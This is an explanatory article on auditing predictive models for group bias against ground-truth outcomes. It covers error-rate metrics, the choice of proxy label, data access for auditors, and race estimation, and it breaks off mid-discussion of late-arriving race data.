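# Auditing AI Models for Bias Against Ground-Truth Data

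## What it means to audit a model against ground truth

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use statistical models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will commit another crime, or how urgently a patient needs care. A bias audit checks whether such a model treats some groups worse than others. One way to do this is to compare the model's output for a large number of people with a record of what actually happened, or what is actually true of them, and count the mistakes for each group. The record used to judge the output is called the ground truth.

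The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. It comes partly from social science, where researchers sent testers to look for housing, or fictitious résumés to employers, and measured whether race changed the response. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including ordinary accuracy tests that report results separately for each group. An audit against ground truth is one of these accuracy tests and involves no experiment on people. Some writers also require the auditors to be separate from the team that built the system, even if both work for the same company.

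### Who runs an audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts auditors by their relationship to the company whose system they examine. First-party auditors are the company's own staff. They tend to have the best access and publish the least, although it became public in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Second-party auditors are contractors. Third-party auditors have no contract with the company and include journalists, academics, campaign groups and public bodies. Regulators can sometimes compel access. Some members of the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, have audited systems in formal cases that ended in enforcement, according to its paper *Algorithmic audit*.

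An auditor's ties to the company probably matter less than what the auditor gets to see, but the two are linked. Pymetrics sells hiring algorithms that score applicants on how they play online games. It paid outside researchers to inspect seven of its models, and they confirmed that training constrained those models to avoid large gaps between groups. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later obtained four million real applications under an agreement that gave the company no veto. They tested 772 positions for gaps between Black applicants and the most-recommended group, and in 10.6% of them the gap was large enough to count as "adverse impact" under US employment guidelines. Both findings can be true, because constraining a model during training doesn't guarantee that the gaps will stay small among the people who later apply.

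### Output, truth and group

For each case, the auditor needs to know what the model produced, what was true, and which group the person belongs to. The audit set consists of the cases for which the auditor has all three. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as race, sex or age, is called the protected attribute.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of a Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs for an unknown face, such as one from a doorbell camera. The testers ran it on photographs of 401 volunteers against a database of about 180,000 images. The output was a list of candidate matches, and the ground truth was each volunteer's identity, which the testers knew. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and gender. When a volunteer's picture was not in the database, any match above the similarity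 threshold had to be false. At a threshold of 0.8, such searches returned false matches 0.04% of the time for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no longer any false matches, but another gap appeared. Among volunteers whose picture was in the database, the system now returned the correct match for 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black subjects. So even though the correct matches were known, whether the system appeared biased depended on the threshold and on which type of error was counted.

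The Home Office, which had commissioned the test, bought a replacement algorithm, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the results. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard nothing until the week before it responded.

Without ground truth, an auditor can still compare selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable result. The pymetrics study worked this way. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold in the US "four-fifths" guideline. Ratios below 0.8 appeared only when the researchers looked at individual positions. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found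 a similar pattern. Women were 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, but for mid-salary jobs the ratio between the two sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786. New York City's law on hiring tools requires audits that look at selection rates, and an audit of only the overall figures would have passed the agency.

A selection rate cannot show whether anyone was wrongly rejected. Bommasani and colleagues state that they do not measure whether the game scores predict anything about job performance, so the rejected applicants might have been good or bad at the job.

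### An example with 2,000 loans

Suppose a lender made 2,000 loans without using a model, and every loan has since been repaid or gone into default. Half the borrowers belong to Group A and half to Group B. An auditor runs a model on the original applications and notes which borrowers it flags as likely to default. Because the model didn't affect who received a loan, the auditor knows the outcome for every borrower, flagged or not. Real lenders rarely have such complete data, because the applicants they refuse leave no repayment record.

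| Group A | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people in a group for whom the outcome is true. Here the outcome is default, and the base rate is 20% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Three more rates measure the model's performance.

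| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Among people for whom the outcome did not happen, the share the model flagged | 80/800 = 10% | 200/600 = 33% |
| False negative rate | Among people for whom the outcome did happen, the share the model failed to flag | 80/200 = 40% | 100/400 = 25% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people the model flagged, the share for whom the outcome happened | 120/200 = 60% | 300/500 = 60% |

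The model looks even-handed to a loan officer because a flagged borrower has a 60% chance of default in either group. But among borrowers who repaid, the model had flagged one in three in Group B and one in ten in Group A. It also missed a larger share of the defaulters in Group A than in Group B.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) recounts a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been classed as high risk. The developer replied that among defendants classed as higher risk, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested. Both were right about the numbers, but when rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both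 measures.

The denominators are easy to get wrong, and a mistake can hide a gap between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone flagged. For the lender, that gives 80/200 in Group A and 200/500 in Group B, which is 40% in both, so the gap disappears. This quantity is actually the false discovery rate, which is one minus the positive predictive value. An auditor should also check what counts as a "positive". In their lending example, Mitchell and colleagues code repayment as the positive outcome and granting the loan as the positive decision, so their false positive rate is labeled the false negative rate in the table above.

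### Three comparisons

The lender example so far compares each output with the real outcome for the same person. Only this comparison can show who was wrongly flagged and who was wrongly passed, so the three rates can't be calculated without it.

An audit against ground truth cannot explain why a gap exists. Any fault in the record also carries over into the audit, and records often measure something other than what matters, such as arrests instead of offences. The audit also covers only people the model assessed. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, a risk tool for arrested people may pass every test on that population even while the police choose unfairly whom to arrest. A single face match can be checked as right or wrong, but a single outcome cannot show that a probability estimate was wrong. If a borrower with a 70% estimated chance of default repays, the estimate may still have been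 correct. Testing it takes the outcomes of many such borrowers, which is why audits of predictions report rates instead of judging individual predictions.

Auditors often lack outcomes for individuals but have a statistic for the population, such as a published default rate for each group. They then compare the share of each group that the model flagged with the share that defaults. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a similar fairness criterion called "base rate tracking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as the requirement that a group's average risk score mirror that group's base rate.

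In the lender example, the model flagged 20% of Group A, and 20% of Group A defaulted. Yet it was wrong about 160 of those 1,000 people, because 80 false alarms canceled out 80 misses. In Group B, it flagged 50%, while 40% defaulted. With 500 flags and only 400 defaulters, at least 100 flags must be false. In fact, 200 were false, and the model also missed 100 defaulters. Comparing the two rates therefore gives only a minimum number of errors, which is zero when the rates match. The comparison also assumes that the default rate describes the same people the model scored. A national default rate may be a poor guide to one bank's customers.

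An auditor can also test for bias without ground truth by giving the model the same case twice, changing only a name or a stated attribute, and comparing the two outputs. This method is adapted from résumé experiments. In the best-known one, which Vecchione and colleagues describe, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with systematically varied résumés, and the Black applicants got markedly fewer callbacks. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the response is good evidence that the altered detail caused it, provided a name signals only race and not also, for example, social class. Comparing error rates across real borrowers does not provide this kind of causal evidence.

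But a difference between two outputs doesn't show which one was right. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports an experiment by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang in which teams of language models triaged an emergency patient with chest pain. Adding the word "Black" to the description made the decision more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and less urgent in none. An auditor would need to know the patient's actual condition to tell whether the decision was too urgent with the word or not urgent enough without it.

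A model can also show no difference in this test and still be biased. If the lender's model never receives the borrower's group as an input, switching the group changes no flags, even though the false positive rates are still 10% and 33%. COMPAS does not take race as an input either, so it would also show no difference.

### Two senses of bias

People use "bias" to mean systematic error and unfair treatment, often both at once. *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry (Birhane, 2026), defines the term with a list that includes both "unjust" and "inaccurate". Auditors need to separate the two meanings because comparing a model with ground truth directly tests only for systematic error.

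*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines a system as statistically biased when it is systematically inaccurate, but adds that this definition doesn't cover all the risks. It also summarises two definitions from US law, neither of which mentions accuracy. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group.

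Suppose the lender had a better model that flagged exactly the 600 people who defaulted. Its false positive and false negative rates would be zero in both groups, so an audit against ground truth would find no errors. Now suppose that Group B defaulted more often because lenders had long charged its members higher interest for no good reason. The record of defaults would still be accurate, but anyone who used the model to refuse loans would harm Group B a second time, by denying its members credit because of defaults that the overcharging caused. Comparing selection rates would at least show a difference between the groups. The model would leave 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B unflagged, a ratio of 0.75, which would fall short of the four-fifths guideline if this were a hiring tool.

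Mitchell and colleagues call this second problem societal bias. They argue that even perfect measurements of crime would be unbiased only in the statistical sense, since crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), likewise writes of algorithms "accurately reproducing real differences between racial groups". *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) gives the milder case of an image search that returns photographs of men for an occupation in which most workers are men. Employment statistics can't show whether that is a fault, because the answer depends on what one thinks an image search is for.

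A model can also be systematically wrong without treating anyone unjustly, for instance by overestimating everybody's risk by the same amount. It isn't always clear whom an error hurts. The defaulters the model missed in Group A were rated safer than they should have been, but a loan that someone cannot repay may also damage their credit.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook handled this. The team asks separately whether a product's goals are fair, whether the written policy is fair, and whether the models and human reviewers apply that policy equally well to every group. Error rates against ground truth help answer the last question. If the team finds no disparity in how the policy is applied and people still have concerns, it re-examines the policy and the product. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test,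 Not Just a Fairness Score*, worry that outside auditors can seldom do this, and that an audit that begins after an institution has set the system's objective may certify an unequal policy.

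## Choosing the outcome that counts as the truth

In the lender example, every loan had either been repaid or gone into default. In practice, as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) points out, creditors must choose how many months of missed payments count as default. The model flagged 200 borrowers in Group B who eventually repaid. Suppose that 80 of them had fallen three months behind along the way, and that nobody in Group A who repaid had. If the auditor counts three missed months as default, 380 of the 500 flagged borrowers in Group B defaulted, or 76%, compared with 60% in Group A. On this measure, the model that looked even-handed to the loan officer looks too harsh on Group A, although none of its predictions has changed.

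### From the decision to the data

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, distinguishes a model's ideal target, which it should predict, from its actual target, which it does predict. An auditor choosing the ground truth faces the same gap between the quantity that matters and the recorded one that stands in for it, which is called a proxy label.

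The auditor first identifies the decision that the model informs and what that decision should achieve, then lists the recorded quantities that could represent this aim. The next step is to check whether each quantity relates to the aim in the same way for every group. A crude proxy can pass this check if its errors are similar across groups. If a record misses a random one in ten true cases in every group, it understates the risk, but the auditor can still use it to compare people with equal scores fairly. That comparison would be unfair if the record missed one in ten cases in one group and three in ten in another.

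Obermeyer and colleagues worked through these steps with a hospital that wanted to check its emergency triage. Triage determines whom the medical team sees first, so it should identify the patients who cannot wait. The hospital's index relied partly on how many resources a patient was likely to use, but resource use varies with race and insurance even among equally urgent cases. Emergency doctors and nurses therefore listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. By that standard, the index was much better at identifying critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients. Because a first assessment is quick, missing an emergency is much worse than raising a false alarm.

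The problem is older than machine learning. The same guide cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for its staff. The job required strength, but the prison system used body size as a proxy instead of testing for it, which discriminated against women.

### A health score that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example. It examines a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. The study used scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients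 at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had insurance and had reported their own race.

The model uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care will cost in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

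Because the programme is for people with the greatest health needs, the researchers compared how ill Black and White patients were at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

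The researchers then simulated what would happen if this gap disappeared. They swapped a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the patients near the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illness recorded during the year that the score was meant to predict, which no model could have used in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity, and a new model would probably not reach it.

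Judged by cost, the same score looks sound. Calibration means agreement between predictions and what happens, and here the test is whether Black and White patients with equal scores go on to have equal outcomes on average. In symbols, for a score *R* and an outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The equation roughly held with cost as *Y*. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who took spending as the ground truth would have passed the model, but the equation did not hold with illness as *Y*.

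Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would then both cost $8,000, and a model that predicted cost correctly would give them the same score. Improving its cost predictions would not remove this disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poor transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

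To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models the same way, each on a different outcome, and looked at the top 3% of patients each one selected.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in the selected group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the selected group | Black patients in the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
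| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

Predicting cost was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer. The programme exists partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A hospital could use the score to forecast its budget without this problem, but the score is biased as a way to find the patients who most need help. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and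 the researchers replaced cost with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, looked for the same pattern in a nationally representative US government survey. Among the tenth of people with the highest spending in 2016, Black respondents averaged 4.9 nights in hospital and White respondents 2.6. Black respondents also had slightly more chronic conditions, 3.8 against 3.5. The gaps were much smaller in the previous cohort, 4.4 against 4.1 nights and 3.74 against 3.69 conditions, so the survey is weaker evidence for the finding than the hospital data.

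In the survey, too, which group appears sicker depends on the measure of illness. In the full 2015–2016 cohort, Black respondents rated their health worse and spent more nights in hospital, but had fewer chronic conditions on average (1.8 against 1.97). One possible reason is that the count includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. The averages are also not adjusted for age.

### A diagnosis in place of a disease

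*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses a US health survey that gave everyone a blood test for diabetes and also recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. The blood test is a better measure of who has the disease, so doctors' diagnoses could be checked against it. The sample had 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70.

They trained a model to predict a diabetes diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Then they compared its risk estimates with a fuller label that counted anyone with a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated the risk for every group, but the error was larger for Black, Asian and Hispanic people than for White people. The likely reason is that people who see a doctor less often are less likely to learn that they have diabetes. The team cites research that supports screening anyone whose risk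 is above 1.5%. A doctor who relied on this model to apply that threshold would screen too few people, especially among minorities.

Including race and ethnicity as inputs did not correct the error, because the model had learned how often each group receives a diagnosis. An auditor with only the diagnoses would have found the model well calibrated. The survey exposed the problem because it tested people whether or not they had been to a doctor.

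### Why more predictors can make a model worse

It seems natural to give a weak model more information. The economist Manski (2022) defends this view in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*. If a doctor knows the true probability of disease for patients with given characteristics, adding another characteristic may improve decisions and cannot make them worse. He applies this to race, and the diabetes data support his argument. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained models on the fuller label, leaving out race and ethnicity meant that nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from.

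Manski's argument assumes that the model estimates the risk of the disease itself. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that the conclusion can fail when the model learns from a proxy. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *X* the existing predictors and *Z* an additional one. A simple model predicts *Y′* from *X*, and a complex model predicts *Y′* from *X* and *Z*. The difference between their average squared errors, both measured against the truth *Y*, is:

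error of complex model − error of simple model = *V* − 2*C*

*V* is the amount by which *Z* reduces the unexplained variance in the proxy, and it is never negative. *C* is the average covariance between the complex model's prediction and the true outcome among people with the same *X*. Adding *Z* improves predictions of the truth only if *C* is more than half of *V*. If *C* is zero or negative, the complex model does worse whenever *Z* changes its predictions.

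When *Z* is a single predictor that enters the model linearly, this means leaving *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the truth, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the predictors, extra information still helps.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with arrest as a proxy for offending, but the same thing can happen in medicine. Suppose a model predicts new diagnoses as a proxy for illness and already uses each patient's number of past diagnoses. Adding the number of doctor visits will improve its predictions, because patients who visit often get more diagnoses. But of two patients with three past diagnoses each, the one who rarely sees a doctor probably has more undiagnosed illness. So among patients with the same number of past diagnoses, more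 visits go with more new diagnoses but less illness, as long as ill people do not visit much more often than healthy people.

They tested the result on a synthetic version of the hospital data from the cost study. Both of their models predicted future cost. The complex model had 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, while the simple one had 128, all about current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the simple model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

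In the *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues advise organisations to concentrate on the target rather than the inputs, since a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. That may be right, but the inputs can still affect the size of the bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which biased labels did more harm when other inputs strongly revealed group membership.

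An auditor who has only the proxy cannot apply the rule, because it depends on how *Z* relates to the true outcome. Worse, comparing the two models' accuracy on the proxy would favour the complex one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people. This subset may be enough to compare models even if it is too small to train one.

### What each kind of reference data gets wrong

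Later events, such as a default or a hospital admission, do not depend on anyone's opinion of the person, but they often reflect circumstances as well as the thing the auditor cares about. The *Playbook* gives the example of models that predict which patients will miss an appointment. The clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but its records of missed appointments also include people who could not get there.

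Whether an event happens can also depend on what someone did to prevent it. If a patient at high risk receives good treatment and stays well, an accurate warning looks like a false alarm in the record. A page from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls the general problem "target specification bias". Decision-makers often want to know what would happen under some other course of action, which no dataset records directly. In the cost study, before Obermeyer and colleagues could use later illness to judge the score, they had to check that the care programme itself had not changed patients' health much.

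Measurements such as blood tests avoid some of these problems, but instruments can be less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, perform poorly in Black patients. Measurements also exist only for people who came in for them, except in surveys that test everyone. Even an accurate measurement may be too narrow. For example, hospitals use a mobility score to help decide where a patient should go after discharge. The score measures physical movement, but a patient's ability to manage at home also depends on whether they can pay for help.

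An expert can weigh things that no instrument records, but experts' mistakes may differ by group, which is a separate problem from ordinary annotation errors. According to the *Playbook*, radiologists who grade arthritis from knee X-rays miss causes of pain that affect underserved patients. An audit that used those grades as the truth would not find the same mistakes in a model.

Auditors can use official statistics when individual outcomes are missing, or as a standard for text that a language model generates, but the statistics have gaps in coverage. The spending survey that Singh and Ramamurthy used covers only civilians living outside institutions, so it leaves out groups such as prisoners. Crime figures based on police records omit crimes that nobody reported.

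For diabetes, the blood test is clearly better than the diagnosis alone, but no kind of data is best for every audit. A record of loan defaults may be better than a loan officer's opinion, while a panel of doctors may give a better measure of urgency than the amount of care each patient received.

### When nobody can name the true outcome

For some decisions, such as hiring, better data will not settle which outcome to predict, because people disagree about what an employer should value. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) discusses a company that wants to predict who will be a good employee and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, this definition counts against them even if they do better in other respects. For a sales job, Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest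 annual sales, working well with others, or whether customers enjoy dealing with the person as measures of merit.

Models trained on past human ratings as the truth can learn the raters' bias, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores and lowered women's, by up to 2.5 points on average, and trained models on the altered scores. With the largest change, a model that used a general numerical representation of the application text put almost no women in its top fifth.

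An auditor who trusted the altered scores would have preferred that model, because it matched them more closely than a model limited to 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. However, the limited model was closer to the original scores. The experiment can identify the better model only because the researchers chose to treat the original scores as the truth. They acknowledge that those scores may also be biased and that people disagree about what admissions should reward. When they judged the selected students by earlier grades and standardised test scores instead, the limited model did well but was not always the best.

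An auditor who has no single true outcome can compare several imperfect ones. The cost study used illness counts, blood pressure and laboratory results. If a gap appears on all of them, a quirk in one measure is unlikely to be the cause. The measures may still share a flaw, since all of these came from patients who had used the hospital. Sometimes the auditor can tell the direction of the error. If doctors more often miss illnesses in Black patients, the count of conditions is too low for them, and the true gap at equal scores is wider than the measured 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

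The measures may also give different results. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used the released hospital data to rank patients by weighted averages of predicted total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness. When they selected the top 10%, more than half of the patients chosen were the same whatever the weights. Selecting those patients is easy to defend because it didn't depend on the choice of target. The other places depended on the weights, and an auditor can report this even without knowing which weights are right.

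Watson-Daniels and colleagues use this approach to compare how often each group is selected, but doubt that error rates can be interpreted in the same way. When the right target is in dispute, it is unclear how to weigh a high false positive rate on one target against a low one on another. An organisation could also abuse the freedom to choose by trying several outcomes and publishing the one on which its model looks fairest. The *Playbook* advises naming the ideal target before working with the data, which makes this harder.

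## Obtaining the outputs, the outcomes and people's group membership

After choosing an outcome, the auditor has to put together the audit set, but a single organisation seldom has the outputs, outcomes and group membership for the same people. A lender has its model's flags and its customers' repayment records but may never have asked about race. A researcher working from court records may know people's race and whether they were rearrested, but not their risk scores.

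### What each level of access allows

The least a company can usefully provide is a table of counts for each group, like the two lender tables, showing how many people the model flagged and how many of them defaulted. Statisticians call this a confusion matrix, and it is enough to calculate all three error rates. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it investigated the Dutch tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowances in 2021. Its analysis still served in court as evidence of indirect discrimination.

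An auditor who has only counts, however, has to accept the company's definitions. For example, nobody could have used the lender's tables to work out how the result changes when three missed months count as default. The auditor also can't look at Black women separately if the company split its figures only by race.

Individual records that include the model's outputs remove both limits. ProPublica obtained such records for COMPAS through a public records request, and researchers studying a risk tool used by US immigration authorities got theirs through court orders.

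An auditor who can query the model can also run cases that the company did not choose, or change one detail of a case and rerun it. In 2016, Lum and Isaac tested PredPol, a crime prediction tool, in this way, using police records and a synthetic population. But the auditor needs a value for every input the model uses, and the current version may not give the score that a person received two years ago.

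Some auditors have records but neither the model's outputs nor the right to query it. If they know what type of model the company uses and how it was set up, they can train a copy on part of the records and audit the copy on the rest. La Quadrature du Net, a French campaign group, had even less information when it examined the family allowance fund's fraud model in 2023. It rebuilt the model and ran it on simulated typical profiles. A copy can show what a model of that kind would do, but the company can reply that its own model behaves differently.

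### How privacy measures distort the figures

Companies often remove or alter data before sharing it, to protect the people in it. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to find out how much this affects the results. They used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income New Yorkers from a US census survey. One model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted who had public health insurance. The team trained each model on 70% of the records, audited it on the other 30%, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

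Because both models had fairly small racial gaps, the team also created versions with large gaps by reassigning people's race so that 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. They then degraded the audit data and counted how often the measured gap stayed within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the full data. The table shows the results for an auditor who has individual records and can obtain the model's outputs.

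| Change to the audit data | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Least important input removed | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records (CTGAN generator) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |

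The large-gap columns probably exaggerate the problem, because race in those versions depends almost entirely on the model's original predictions, so anything that changes the predictions shrinks the gap. An estimate outside the interval may also be close enough to the right figure to support the same conclusion.

Small samples sometimes showed a gap in the wrong direction. When the true gap in the parole data was 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500.

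Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones, were the worst option. All four generators understated the gap whenever there was one, and the records from one of them, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal whatever the real data showed. A company could share such records in good faith and still hide a serious disparity.

Counts give much more reliable estimates. Under differential privacy, a company adds random noise to the figures it releases so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A parameter, ε, controls the amount of noise, which in this study averaged 1/ε people per count, or two people when ε is 0.5 and 20 when it is 0.05. In the lender example, 20 extra false alarms in Group A would raise its false positive rate from 10% to about 12%, while two would barely change it. At ε = 1, every estimate from the full audit sets fell within the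 interval, but only 20% to 65% did when the audit set had 1,000 people. Even with so few people, Zaccour and colleagues judge that ε values of 0.5 or more would be very unlikely to mislead an auditor.

An auditor who can choose between noisy counts and synthetic records should take the counts. Training a copy of the model also worked, but it used up most of the records. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get estimates within the interval 90% of the time, and would also have needed accurate information about the model's type and settings.

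### When nobody has recorded the group

The auditor can find out which group people belong to by asking them, linking the records to another source, or estimating it. For a characteristic such as ethnicity, a person's own answer is usually the best available, and the volunteers in the police face recognition test gave theirs. But not everyone answers, and those who do may differ from those who don't. The auditor can partly check this by comparing the model's outputs for the two groups, because the outputs exist for everybody. If the model flags 30% of the people who answered and 45% of those who did not, the first group does not represent the second.

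The same check works for linked records, for example when an auditor matches a clinic's patients to an insurer's files. Matching tends to fail for people who have moved or changed their name, so the auditor should compare the model's outputs for matched and unmatched people before dropping anyone.

Estimation is common in the United States, where researchers often use a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, or BIFSG. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, then adjusts it for the first name and the neighbourhood:

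P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. It outputs a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a person is Black.

Even a fairly accurate estimate of group membership can badly distort a gap between groups. For example, a method might misclassify 20% of each group among the 1,400 borrowers in the lender example who repaid their loans.

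| How the auditor assigned the groups | False positive rate, "Group A" | False positive rate, "Group B" | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 80/800 = 10% | 200/600 = 33% | 23 points |
| 20% wrong, at random | 104/760 = 14% | 176/640 = 28% | 14 points |
| 20% wrong, linked to address | 20/760 = 3% | 260/640 = 41% | 38 points |

In the second row, the errors have nothing to do with whom the model flags. They mix the two groups together and shrink the gap:

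measured gap = true gap × (share of "B" labels that are right − share of "A" labels that are wrong)

Here that is 23.3 × (0.75 − 0.16), or about 14 points. An auditor who knew how often the labels were wrong could reverse this calculation.

The third row shows what can happen if the model also relies on address. Members of Group B who live in mostly Group A areas get the label "A", and the model seldom flags them. Members of Group A who live in mostly Group B areas get the label "B", and the model flags them often. The method is as accurate as before, but the measured gap is now far too large. The auditor can't tell which situation applies without knowing the true group membership of at least some people.

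Analysts often use the probabilities directly instead of assigning each person to one group. If *p* is a person's probability of belonging to a group and *Y* is 1 if the model flagged them and 0 otherwise, the group's estimated rate is Σ*pY* / Σ*p*. This avoids arbitrary cut-offs, but two people with the same name and address still count equally towards each group, whatever their race. If the model treats them differently because of race, the calculation spreads that difference over both groups.

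### When the group data arrive late

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates of patients' race with the race reported later. It used timestamped records from more than 1,000 US primary care practices, covering 5.3 million adults whose race eventually became known. For 73% of them, race reached the database after the first opportunity to report it, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. Some patients may have told their doctor much earlier, since the dates show when the registry received the information, but an outside auditor would still have had to wait until then.

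The team calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group among 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018. They did this first with the race data available at the end of the quarter, when 59% of patients had a recorded race, and again when the data were complete. The health records stayed the same, so any change in the rates came from the race data that arrived late.

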